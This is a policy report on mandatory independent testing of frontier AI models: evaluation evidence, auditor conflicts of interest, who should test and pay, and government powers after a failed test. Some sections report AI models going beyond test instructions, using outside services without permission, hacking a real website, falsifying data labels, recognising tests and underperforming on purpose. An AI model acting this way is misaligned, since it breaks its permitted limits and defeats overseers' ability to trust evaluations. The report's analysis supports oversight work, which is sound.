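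When AISI stated more explicitly that the internet was off limits, the number fell to 2 in 500. Clear instructions evidently prevent most of this behaviour. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that the rate was 29.2% in a later AISI test. The rate therefore depends heavily on the scenario, and a legal cap on the rate of misbehaviour would mean little unless the law also specified the scenario.

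Apollo had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could read its reasoning on two of those days. In one task, the model had to label data for research into AI welfare. It falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. At face value, Astra's rate was about 200 times lower.

Apollo judged that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, given the short testing period and the model's awareness that it might be in a test. Astra's notes mentioned that possibility in 41.1% of samples at one high setting for reasoning effort, and in 50.6% at the highest setting. *GPT-6 Astra: the system card, alignment and what comes next*, a review on LessWrong, is also sceptical of OpenAI's claim that some of the improved behaviour is good news and not a warning sign. The drop in falsified labels could mean that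 the model is more honest or that it has become better at spotting tests.

### Whether outside testing has changed a release

GPT-6.2 Astra is the closest thing to a recent case of outside testing changing a release. Thesis9 reports that AISI tested the model before launch and that OpenAI then released it with tighter safeguards on risky cybersecurity requests and extra vetting for users who wanted broader access. AISI's results may have caused these changes, but the order of events doesn't prove it. OpenAI had already rated the previous model Critical in September and strengthened its protections, so it would probably have restricted the new one anyway. OpenAI also published the system card only four days after AISI's tests ended, which left little time to design new safeguards.

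There is better evidence that outside testers improve safeguards in smaller ways. OpenAI describes a programme of internal and external jailbreak testing in which it fixes the weaknesses that testers find, then checks later models against the same attacks. This is useful, but it is a much smaller effect than stopping or delaying a release.

Cases where outside testing led a company to change a model may be hard to find partly because companies have no duty to record them. The public can't compare the released model with the one the company would have released without the tests. A law could fix this at little expense by requiring each developer to state what outside testers found and what it changed in response.

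### Why a clean result is weak evidence of safety

A model that fails a test may pass on another attempt. A model that succeeds one time in five still has a 7% chance of failing twelve times in a row, and an attacker who pays a few hundred dollars per attempt can afford far more than twelve. AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time or different prompts.

A model can also fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Claude Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at industrial attacks, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. A newer version of the model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

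Tests can easily miss rare behaviour. If a model acts outside its instructions in 0.4% of runs, as Astra did under AISI's stricter wording, a tester who runs the scenario 100 times has a 67% chance of never seeing it happen. If customers ran a million similar tasks, the same rate would produce about 4,000 incidents. As a rule of thumb, when a behaviour never appears in *n* independent runs, a tester can be 95% confident only that its true rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that something happens less than once in 100,000 runs, the tester needs about 300,000 runs without it, and the result holds only for situations like the one tested.

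More runs cannot solve the problem of evaluation awareness, because a model that notices it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. A model may also behave worse in a test because it believes the situation is simulated. Astra often considered that AISI's scenario might be simulated, and AISI accepts that its evidence would be notably weaker if the model attacked only targets it had correctly identified as fake. But AISI adds that in earlier security incidents, other developers' models had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before exceeding their instructions. A model that is careless whenever it believes it is in a simulation is therefore dangerous if that belief is sometimes wrong.

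Evaluators can make models less likely to recognize a test by making it resemble ordinary work. OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its staff had given its coding agent, with another model simulating the results of Astra's actions. Astra's notes showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these runs, far below the rates Apollo found. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model's notes showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious violations than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is better evidence of improvement than Apollo's figures, though it relies on the models writing down what they notice.

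A model might also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly on a test. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform without being caught when researchers told it to, which is different from a model choosing to do so on its own. Even so, testers can no longer assume that a poor score reflects a model's best effort. AISI has compared ten methods of detecting deliberate underperformance. The need to detect it is one of the best reasons to give testers access to a model's internals.

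These difficulties cast less doubt on a successful attack than on a failed one. A model can hide its ability to break into a network by failing on purpose. But if it does break in, and evaluators have ruled out cheating and errors in the set-up, the success proves that it has the ability, whether or not it knew about the test.

A clean result is even weaker evidence when the testing period is short. Apollo could study six scenarios in three days, but it could not have run a trial with hundreds of novices in that time. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI's proposal for mandatory tests would let a developer release its model if CAISI missed a deadline. A staff shortage at CAISI could then allow a release just as a clean result would.

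Test results also go out of date as developers refine their models and customers connect them to new tools. In October AISI reported that removing dangerous data before training was an effective safeguard for open-weight protein models, but that it might not last if somebody later fine-tuned them.

The tests become outdated almost as quickly. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February AISI estimated that the length of hacking task frontier models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. Three months earlier, it had estimated eight months. The Zero Energy range took five months to build, about one doubling period, and models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI said it had expected the range to last much longer. Once every new model passes a test, evaluators can no longer use it to tell the models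 apart and need a harder one.

### When a test does harm

Realistic tests can also be dangerous. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two incidents last summer, one involving AISI and the other Irregular. AISI had given several models live internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, but had not told them exactly how they were allowed to use it. It later identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which used outside accounts and services without permission, and the rest involved another developer's models. Security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the evaluation began, and AISI contained the activity within about an hour.

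Irregular meant to run its test offline, but a configuration error connected it to the internet. The target's made-up name happened to match a real website's address, and the model broke into that site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise.

These accidents matter for a mandate because compulsory testing would give more people access to models without safeguards. A legislature that orders developers to provide this access should also require testers to meet security standards, including isolated networks, constant monitoring, and rules on when to stop and whom to notify. Isolation can make tests less realistic, since a model may perform worse without internet access than it would for a criminal who connects it to the internet. Evaluators can partly make up for this by supplying a large library of tools offline.

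### Whether the methods are ready for a mandate

The Institute for Security and Technology argued in June 2026 that OpenAI's plan for mandatory evaluation depends on agreed testing methods that do not yet exist. It found none for loss of control or recursive self-improvement (AI that accelerates the development of better AI), or even for cyberattacks and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. In its view, the plan gives single sentences to tasks that would take years, and a duty to monitor something that nobody can define cannot bind anyone. It cites the 2022 US law on reporting cyber incidents as a warning, because four years later officials had still not settled which incidents companies must report.

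Supporters of a mandate can reply that the methods are immature partly because outsiders have had too little access. The institute itself says the government lacks the access to models, the methods and the developers' talent that frontier evaluations require. A law could provide the access at once. Methods would then improve through use, as they have at AISI, which has tested frontier systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI moved from question-and-answer tests to networks with planted weaknesses, and then to a network with none planted. A guaranteed supply of models to test would also give universities and private evaluators a reason to train specialists and build harder tests.

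AISI's record supports only part of this reply, because the institute made that progress with the developers' consent. Compulsion would give testers access to companies that refuse, and better terms from those that agree, such as more time and a view of the model's reasoning. It would not quickly produce people who know how to use that access. The law on cyber incidents also suggests that creating a legal duty doesn't by itself settle how to define a difficult term.

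The strength of the objection also depends on the harm. Tests can be useful even without agreed methods. Evaluators may disagree about the best test of hacking ability, but Zero Energy and Irregular's challenges both showed a large and dangerous increase in it. A legislature could require tests of that kind today. It could also require testing for loss of control, but there is no sound basis yet for setting a pass mark.

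### Finding danger and certifying safety

A law should treat positive and negative test results differently, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 models have some dangerous ability, and that a test detects it in 60% of those models and gives a false alarm for 5% of the harmless ones. The test flags 160 models, of which 120, or 75%, are dangerous. Of the 840 models that pass, 80 are dangerous, so passing lowers the chance that a model has the ability from 20% to about 9.5%. That reduction is worthwhile, but officially certifying those models as safe would be wrong for nearly one in ten. Nobody knows the true detection rate for any frontier test, which is another reason not to certify models this way.

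Current tests can therefore support a duty to look for danger and to act on what the testers find. A law could require developers to give independent testers a version of the model without safeguards, access to its reasoning, and a minimum time for testing, perhaps several weeks. The testers could publish how much computing power they used, how many attempts they made and how often the model detected that it was being tested, because readers need these details to interpret a test that found no danger. A substantial change to the model or its tools would require a new test. If the testers find a danger, the law could require specific steps, such as tighter security for the weights or a warning to the companies whose software the model can attack.

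Tests can sometimes support a limited claim of safety. If a model fails even the easy parts of a task after serious efforts to elicit its best performance, evaluators can argue that it falls far short of the dangerous ability. AISI published a template in 2024 for making this argument about hacking. Developers of smaller models may still be able to use it, but frontier developers no longer can, so they must argue instead that their safeguards will hold. That claim is harder to test because it covers every future attack, not just what the model can do when tested. The argument fails once an open-weight model is released, because users can remove its safeguards.

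## Who should do the testing and who should pay

Even a good test is of little use if the tester cannot access the model or has a reason to be lenient with its developer. Lawmakers can choose from four main arrangements: a government institute, a licensed verifier (a private body that the government approves to assess developers), an auditor hired by the developer, and government examiners stationed at the company.

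| Arrangement | Access | Expertise | Independence | Capacity | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Whatever the developer agrees to | Strong, with secret knowledge of weapons | No developer money, but exposed to politicians | Limited by public budgets and pay | Often days, before a release |
| Licensed verifier | A legal right to records, staff and systems | A few good groups; the rest must grow | Depends on who chooses and pays | Could grow with demand | Reports twice a year |
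| Auditor hired by the developer | Set by contract unless the law says more | Varies with the firm | Weak | Could grow with demand | At intervals |
| Resident examiners | Full access to sites and models | Deep knowledge of one company | No developer money, but may grow close to its staff | About a dozen people per company | Continuous |

### Government institutes

AISI grew out of a British government taskforce that started in 2023 with £100 million. By 2025 it had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. CAISI has been much smaller. It opened as the US AI Safety Institute, for which Congress set aside up to $10 million in 2024, and the Trump administration renamed it the following year. The draft Great American AI Act would give it $100 million a year, which the Cato Institute expects to be well above CAISI's forecast costs. According to Bullock, the bill would also move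 CAISI out of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which does not regulate, and give it some regulatory powers.

Government testers are better placed than private firms to judge whether a model could help someone design a nuclear weapon, because a tester has to know which details matter and governments keep those details secret. A public institute also has no fees to lose if a developer dislikes its findings.

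The weak point of this arrangement is that neither institute can make a developer hand over a model. A company that dislikes a result can therefore offer less time or a more restricted version for the next test. This gives the institute a reason to be tactful, even though it funds its own work. AISI reported frankly on OpenAI's models, and there is no public sign that it has softened a result. Still, a legal right of access would remove the temptation to do so at very little cost.

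### Auditors that the developer chooses and pays

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act instead makes developers hire auditors. The audits must be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and carried out by people with "demonstrated competence". Bullock considers these phrases too vague to guarantee a working system, because the act gives no state agency explicit authority to write the detailed rules. AI safety has no equivalent of the generally accepted standards that the accounting profession spent decades writing, so each auditor can largely choose its own standards.

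The companies that signed the September accord with President Trump face the same problem. They must hire their auditors by 31 December, but Stan reports that their minimum internal standards for safety controls are not due until 31 January. The auditors may have no agreed standard to audit against for the first month, and after that they will use the companies' own standards.

Vague standards do the most damage when the auditor benefits from interpreting them generously. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $2 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for five years. If a harsh report raises the chance of dismissal by 40 percentage points, it costs the auditor about $4 million in expected profit. A lenient report costs the auditor money only if a disaster follows and investigators trace it back to a bad audit. If there is a 2% chance of that, and it would cost the auditor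 $50 million in damages and lost clients, the expected cost is $1 million, so the auditor can expect to come out $3 million ahead by being lenient.

An auditor paid by the developer can favour it without lying, because much of the evidence about a frontier model is ambiguous and the auditor can resolve each doubt in the client's favour and sincerely believe the result. Even if payment did not affect any auditor's judgement, developers could keep rehiring lenient auditors until the strict ones left the market.

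Auditors paid by developers still have a reason to protect their reputations, because approval that everyone knows is worthless is not worth buying. A developer that wants to win over hospitals or insurers might choose a strict auditor. But the accounting firm Arthur Andersen also had a reputation to protect, and it still approved accounts that concealed the debts of the energy company Enron. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $52 million, over half of it for work other than auditing. After Enron collapsed, Congress set up a board to inspect auditors and barred them from selling most consulting services to companies they audit.

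Evaluators have proposed similar rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would bar developers from owning or governing the organisations that evaluate them. It would also bar evaluators from having other significant business with the developer or accepting payment that depends on their findings. These conditions are sensible, but even when the fee is flat, the developer's decision to renew the contract may well depend on what the evaluator reported.

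### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid

The best experimental evidence on this problem comes from pollution control. The Indian state of Gujarat required certain industrial plants to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator on a two-year trial and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

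- the plant no longer chose its auditor, who came to it by random assignment;
- a central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee;
- technicians went back and repeated a random sample of the auditor's measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked in both systems at once were more truthful in the new one, which suggests that the incentives mattered more than individual auditors' honesty.

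Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest fall compared with the usual differences between plants, and the heaviest polluters cut the most. The researchers could attribute these effects to the new system because plants were assigned to it at random. They could not say exactly how much each of the four changes contributed, since the plants got all four together.

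Some of this should transfer to AI. Illinois has now written into law the same conflict of interest that existed in Gujarat, and there is no obvious reason it would influence AI auditors less. It may influence them more, because their findings are harder to check.

The effect may not be the same size for AI, because the two settings differ in at least three ways. First, a pollution auditor compares a number with a legal limit, and a second technician can repeat the measurement the same week, whereas an AI auditor often has to judge whether a safeguard is adequate, and two honest experts may disagree. Second, random assignment requires a good supply of competent auditors, and frontier AI has only a handful. Third, the plants had reason to clean up because Gujarat's regulator could punish them and could even close them. If nobody can act on an honest audit of an AI developer, the developer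 may ignore it.

Repeat checks are possible in AI, but in a different form. A regulator could give auditors a model with a deliberately planted flaw and see who found it. Researchers at Anthropic tried this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, all with access to the model's weights and training data. The fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. A regulator that ran such exercises every year would learn which auditors were competent, and auditors would have a reason to be thorough even when a client preferred otherwise.

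### Licensed verifiers

Section 112 of the draft Great American AI Act is meant to keep the private auditor but remove the conflict of interest. CAISI would license the verifiers and could withdraw a licence. According to Bullock, it would also have to write rules on other subjects, including conflicts of interest, the disclosure of verifiers' funding and the minimum content of an audit. That is much more than Illinois has. According to the Cato Institute, developers would have to give their verifier access to "unredacted materials, records, personnel, systems" and anything else it reasonably needed. The verifier would audit the company twice a year and send its reports to CAISI.

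In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, argues that the law should make every frontier developer buy verification, an idea she helped devise about a decade ago. She says the government can't just pay CAISI to run the tests because the tests do not exist yet. Tens of billions of dollars go into building AI and almost nothing into measuring it. The best independent work comes from a few small groups, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which depend on whatever access they can negotiate. Hadfield argues that a legal requirement would bring investors and researchers into the field and make the science advance much faster.

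Evaluation does need to speed up. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes AI systems evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them, and AISI's experience with its hardest hacking test suggests the same. Hadfield is also right that a guaranteed market attracts money.

Requiring developers to hire verifiers may not produce thorough testing. Developers would want a valid report with as little trouble as possible, and a better test means more trouble. Competition would therefore make verification cheaper and quicker before it made it more thorough, unless CAISI rewarded verifiers for finding problems, for example by using planted flaws. A firm that invents a good test may also keep it to itself, whereas AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations.

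Parts of the draft make rubber-stamping more likely. In the Cato Institute's account, developers would pick their own verifier from the licensed firms, which would bring back the conflict of interest that Gujarat removed unless CAISI's rules dealt with it. Verifiers would also be immune from lawsuits over the models they audit, except in cases of wilful misconduct. In the earlier example, the fear of damages was part of the $1 million that weighed against leniency, and immunity would remove most of that part. Without any protection, though, few firms would want to vouch for a frontier model, since one accident could bankrupt them. A cap on damages would reassure them while keeping some of the threat.

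The bill's timetable also weakens Hadfield's argument about investment. Audits would begin a year into the scheme's three-year life, so a new verifier deciding whether to hire 50 scientists could count on only two years of work, or about four reports per client.

It is also unclear how much testing the verifiers would do. Hadfield compares their work to crash-testing a product, not auditing whether a company kept its word. Bullock and the Cato Institute describe something closer to an audit of the company's safety documents and its efforts to reduce risk. Verifiers who mostly read documents would add little to the science of measurement, so if Congress wants the benefit Hadfield promises, it should require them to run their own tests.

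Hashim and colleagues found that two later bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act (Representative Trahan's revised bill), still rely on licensed verifiers, while the SAFE AI Act would instead put government evaluators inside the companies.

### Examiners inside the company

Supporters of resident examiners borrow the idea from industries where the government already keeps staff on site. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy paper that names no author, cites the supervision of large banks and nuclear power stations, and the Pentagon staff who work inside weapons factories. It proposes placing a team of federal examiners in each company that develops the most advanced models. The examiners would have full access to buildings and models, and would review safeguards while a model is being developed. Their remit would cover national security, but not business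 decisions or content moderation.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Frontier Scenario* describes a fictional year in which a team of 10 to 12 examiners is permanently stationed at an invented company called Unicorn AI. The examiners read the company's internal test results and the records of who raised a concern with whom, but they do not approve its research plans. Because they are there every day, they notice when an evaluation that used to take six weeks takes two, and they can ask why. The story is an advocacy group's fiction and cannot establish whether the scheme would work, but the shortened evaluation illustrates what an outsider with three days' access would miss.

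The Hugging Face incident is an example of what examiners might catch if they were continuously present. An examiner reading OpenAI's incident logs would have had weeks to ask why the evaluation was still running, whereas a twice-yearly audit might have come too late.

Private evaluators could do some of this work. In September several chief executives of AI companies committed to hosting outside evaluators with the kind of access employees have. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that evaluators start by assessing how a company monitors its internal AI agents, what those agents are permitted to do, and whether its models are aligned. It also recommends continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. The paper adds that working inside the company allows deeper access under tighter security, an advantage after two outside tests went wrong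 over the summer.

A company can ask a private evaluator to leave. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. Apollo would probably like to do such work itself, so it has an interest in generous terms, but that doesn't make the warning wrong. Federal examiners with a statutory right of access would solve at least the access problem.

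Federal examiners who work alongside a company's staff for years may start to see things as the company does. For this reason, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long an inspector may stay at one plant, usually to seven years. Examiners may also see a problem but fail to press the company to fix it. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, its Federal Reserve supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it, about three times the average for similar banks.

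In its scenario, Americans for Responsible Innovation guards against resident examiners growing too trusting of a company by having other people test the model. The testers come from a national laboratory and specialise in one kind of risk, which they test for at every company. They have 30 days with a version of the model without safeguards, and they run tests the company has never seen. If they find a problem that a resident examiner missed, she would have to explain why she missed it.

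The number of staff needed is manageable. With Unicorn, the imagined scheme covers twelve companies, so a team of 10 to 12 for each would require 120 to 144 examiners. At $300,000 each a year, they would cost $36 million to $43 million, well under half of CAISI's proposed budget. Recruiting them would be harder than paying them, because AISI has needed several years to assemble a technical staff of about that size. Hashim and colleagues see delay as the main problem with the SAFE AI Act, since most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

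### Political misuse and scarce talent

A government can misuse any tester that answers to it. After the June order against Fable 5, Anthropic objected that rival models could do the same thing and that officials had shown almost none of their evidence. The officials may have been right, but outsiders could not tell whether the order was a genuine warning or an attempt to punish a company out of favour. More government testing would not help outsiders judge this if the results stayed secret.

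The Cato Institute sees private verifiers as a protection against this, because a government that invented a danger would have to contend with a verifier's independent finding that there was none. The protection is weaker than it looks, since CAISI would issue the verifiers' licences and could revoke them. A verifier that contradicted the administration over a major model would risk its whole business. Congress could reduce this pressure by letting verifiers appeal to a court before they lose a licence, and by requiring officials to show the developer the evidence against its model, in confidence if necessary.

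A government might also misuse its role by ignoring a real danger. Bullock notes that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, whose department would run the new system, has generally been sceptical about AI safety. Bullock would still set the system up now, because officials need years to become competent and a later administration may need them quickly. That is a fair argument for building up CAISI, but the risk of a government ignoring a danger is a reason not to make it the only tester, since several testers with different employers are harder to silence than one.

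A shortage of skilled testers limits every arrangement. Private firms can offer higher salaries than the government, but in the first few years they would hire many of their experts from AISI, CAISI and the existing research groups, so adding testing organisations would barely increase the country's supply of testers. Over time, steady demand would give students a reason to train for the work. A government that wants good testers sooner will have to pay above its normal salary scales, as the national laboratory does in the Unicorn story.

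### Dividing the work and the bill

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, would use both public and private testers. The committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) presents her framework as six principles, with no legislative text yet. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that NIST would set the standards, government and third-party groups would test models continuously, and independent audits would confirm that companies complied. A committee aide said national security experts would be suited to tests for biological or nuclear weapons, while a private group might know more about testing whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments.

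This division makes sense because it matches each side's existing expertise. Apollo has spent years studying deception but cannot see the secret files on weapons design. Where both sides are competent, as in hacking, having both test the same model would provide the kind of repeat measurement that kept Gujarat's auditors honest.

A bill would still have to settle who chooses the private testers and who pays them. The Gujarat results favour letting the regulator choose the testers and paying them from a common fund. With so few qualified groups, the choice could not be truly random, but CAISI could rotate them so that no tester's income depended on pleasing one developer. CAISI would also have to exclude any group that did other work for the developer being tested.

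Developers can reasonably be asked to pay for testing, since they create the risk and can afford it. If 12 companies split a $100 million annual fund equally, each would pay a little over $8 million, while a single leading model costs hundreds of millions to develop. A charge based on revenue or training compute would be fairer to smaller companies.

A common fund does not make the regulator completely independent of the companies that pay into it. American drug manufacturers have paid fees towards the review of their medicines since 1992, and the money let the Food and Drug Administration hire more reviewers and decide faster. But Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates performance targets with the industry. Congress could avoid such bargaining over AI testing by setting the fee formula in permanent law and keeping the testers' methods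 and deadlines out of any talks with the companies that pay.

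## What government could do after a failed test

A safety test protects people only if someone acts on the result. If testers find that a new model can hack into power stations, its developer may fix the problem or hold the model back, but it has spent hundreds of millions of dollars and has customers waiting, which gives it a reason to release the model anyway. Governments could respond in many ways, from publishing the finding to ordering the developer to switch the model off. Any such power needs a trigger (the event or risk that lets officials use it), a standard of proof (how sure they must be) and some right of appeal.

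The table's examples come from the EU's AI Act, which is in force, and two bills before Congress: Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, and the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Obernolte introduced in July.

| Power | Example | Trigger | Standard of proof | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the finding | FRONTIER Act | A licensed verifier finishes a report, good or bad | None | The developer may redact secrets; officials can review what it removed |
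| Demand fixes | EU AI Act | An official evaluation points to a large-scale risk | "Serious and substantiated concern" | EU courts |
| Fine | EU AI Act | The developer breaks a duty or ignores a demand | Intent or negligence | A hearing first, then EU judges, who can change the amount |
| Delay or block release | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | The developer has not taken part in testing | Proof of non-participation, not of danger | None in the bill |
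| Recall | EU AI Act | Officials find it "necessary and appropriate" | Not specified | EU courts |
| Pause training | FRONTIER Act, final order | Development presents an imminent catastrophic risk | A written finding with its factual basis | A hearing in the department, then a federal court |
| Emergency shutdown | FRONTIER Act, provisional order | The same risk, on a preliminary view | "Adequate evidence" | A hearing in the department, but normally no court yet |

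Publishing a bad test result lets customers, such as hospitals, choose another model, but it may also attract criminals to the model that failed. The FRONTIER Act therefore lets developers remove details that would endanger cybersecurity or public safety, as long as they describe what they removed and why. The government is also a customer, and OpenAI's plan for federal rules includes a "procurement gate" on what the government buys. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that this gate, like the plan's mandatory tests, relies on methods that do not exist yet.

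A demand for fixes needs a deadline and a penalty. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would have 14 days to tell their verifier what they had done or planned to do about each recommendation. The verifier would then have seven days to judge whether that was enough, and the Commerce Department would receive its opinion within 30 days of the original report. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

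Fines deter only if they exceed the profit from the violation. The FRONTIER Act's ordinary maximum is $1 million per violation per day, which a company making $15 million a day in profit from a model could treat as a routine expense. Ignoring an emergency order would cost up to $10 million a day, still less than that profit, but anyone who wilfully broke the order could also go to prison for up to ten years. Prison may deter managers more than fines, which they can pass on to shareholders. In the EU, a fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would cost a company with $40 billion in sales $1.2 billion.

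Blocking and recalling a model differ mainly in timing. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can obey either order within hours, but neither order can retrieve open weights that people have already downloaded. A pause in training comes early enough to prevent those downloads, but officials must order it on the weakest evidence, because they can test only saved copies of an unfinished model. A pause is also expensive. If 100,000 chips rent for $2 an hour each, leaving them idle for 45 days costs $216 million, though the developer could use some of them for other work.

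Shutting down a model can itself cause harm if hospitals or banks depend on it. The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary restrict only certain users, uses or channels, or allow a model to run only with specified safeguards. For example, the secretary could block unknown customers from using the model's hacking tools while letting a hospital keep using it to summarise notes. An order would also cover modified versions of the model and, unless the secretary decided otherwise, later models trained in substantial part on its outputs.

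### The powers that are already law

The European Commission's powers over frontier models are the widest that any legislature in Europe or America has enacted. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through outside experts. It can then ask the developer to comply with the AI Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these "requests", but a developer that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the Commission can open a structured dialogue with the developer and make any commitments the developer offers binding.

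The Act has no pass mark, so a failed test has no automatic consequence. Officials use the evaluation as evidence when deciding what to do. Article 93, which lists the measures available to them, does not expressly mention a pause in training, although a demand to reduce a risk might cover one. A developer can challenge the Commission's decision in the EU's courts but must normally obey it in the meantime unless a judge suspends it.

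OpenAI and Anthropic may be the first companies to face these powers. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both, possibly within the month, over AI agents that got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Judges have not yet decided how much evidence makes a concern "substantiated", or whether the Act covers models that were never on sale.

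American state laws are much weaker after a failed test. California's SB 53 makes developers report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger, as Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties. The law gives no official the power to stop a model. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) lists this among its objections and argues that a federal law would need to let experts plan for an emergency and act on it. *Simple summary of AI safety laws*, a post on LessWrong, adds that the American penalties are small and that victims would have to seek damages separately under ordinary liability law.

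### Mythos and the order against Fable 5

The most forceful government action against a frontier model so far came from a country with no statute on such models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to find and exploit software flaws. The company did not put it on general sale, and first gave access to selected organisations so that they could repair their own systems.

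The announcement changed opinions in Washington. Bullock recounts that Trump administration officials had spent months dismissing national security worries about AI, and had mainly responded to the subject by trying to override state safety laws. Now some of them considered compulsory licensing modelled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Representative Trahan, who had favoured more oversight, wrote that she backed a joint bill with Obernolte, a long-standing advocate of preemption, because of Mythos. The president's executive order of 2 June was milder, calling for a voluntary programme, led by the National Security Agency, to evaluate models' hacking ability before release.

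The government stopped relying on consent ten days later, on 12 June, when the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to forbid Anthropic to give foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos. American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export even within the United States. Few online services can check every user's nationality, so Anthropic withdrew the model from the public altogether.

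The government issued the order because of a vulnerability, and people still disagree about how serious it was. Anthropic said it had seen almost none of the evidence. It had few ways to contest the order, because Congress has exempted decisions under the main export-control law from the usual statute on judicial review. The government used one of its strongest powers without publishing what would trigger it or stating a standard of proof, and Anthropic had no proper appeal.

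Supporters of clear statutory powers think the episode helps their case whether or not the danger was real. If it was, officials lacked a suitable power, since an order about foreigners would not by itself have kept the model from an American criminal. If it wasn't, Anthropic needed a quick way to prove it. Representative Ted Lieu wanted the government to have "clear authority and process", and cited the White House's clampdowns on OpenAI and Anthropic models when he proposed an AI shutdown bill in July, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

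People who distrust official discretion, by contrast, see little reason to give a permanent power to impose bans to an administration that went from a voluntary programme to a de facto ban in ten days. A statute might make such orders more common, because officials would no longer have to worry that they lacked a clear legal basis. Foreign governments noticed the danger too. Politico reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a US "kill switch" over technology that other countries use.

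These arguments, one about the lack of a lawful power and the other about the lack of limits on it, conflict less than they seem to. A statute can both grant the power and limit it, if it also stops government from using the old route.

### The American bills and California's plan

None of the American proposals in this table is law.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model, and when | Status in early December 2026 |
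|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (S. 2938) | Nobody, once the developer takes part in testing | Introduced in the Senate, September 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | The commerce secretary, for an imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced in the House in July; Trahan has since revised it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The homeland security secretary, after loss of control or serious harm | House proposal from July |
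| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar talks | The government, for certain models it judges unsafe | No bill text made public when the terms emerged in September |
| Anthropic's draft | A court, for 45 days | Leaked discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | A regulator, by withholding approval | Introduced in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | The commerce secretary, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous | House discussion draft |
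| California's recommendations | The state, in an emergency | Advice to the governor |

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require testing before a model is deployed, but the model wouldn't have to pass. According to the bill's text in AGORA, a database of AI laws, a developer would have to take part in an Energy Department testing programme and hand over whatever the programme needs before deploying a model. This could include the weights, code and training data. Developers who broke this rule would be fined at least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum. A developer whose model did terribly would receive a formal report and could then release the model. But the bill sets no deadline for the testing and has no appeal procedure, so an official who kept asking for more material might hold a model back indefinitely. MIRI, a research group worried about superintelligence, supports the bill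 in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) but regrets that it doesn't require disclosure before training or internal use.

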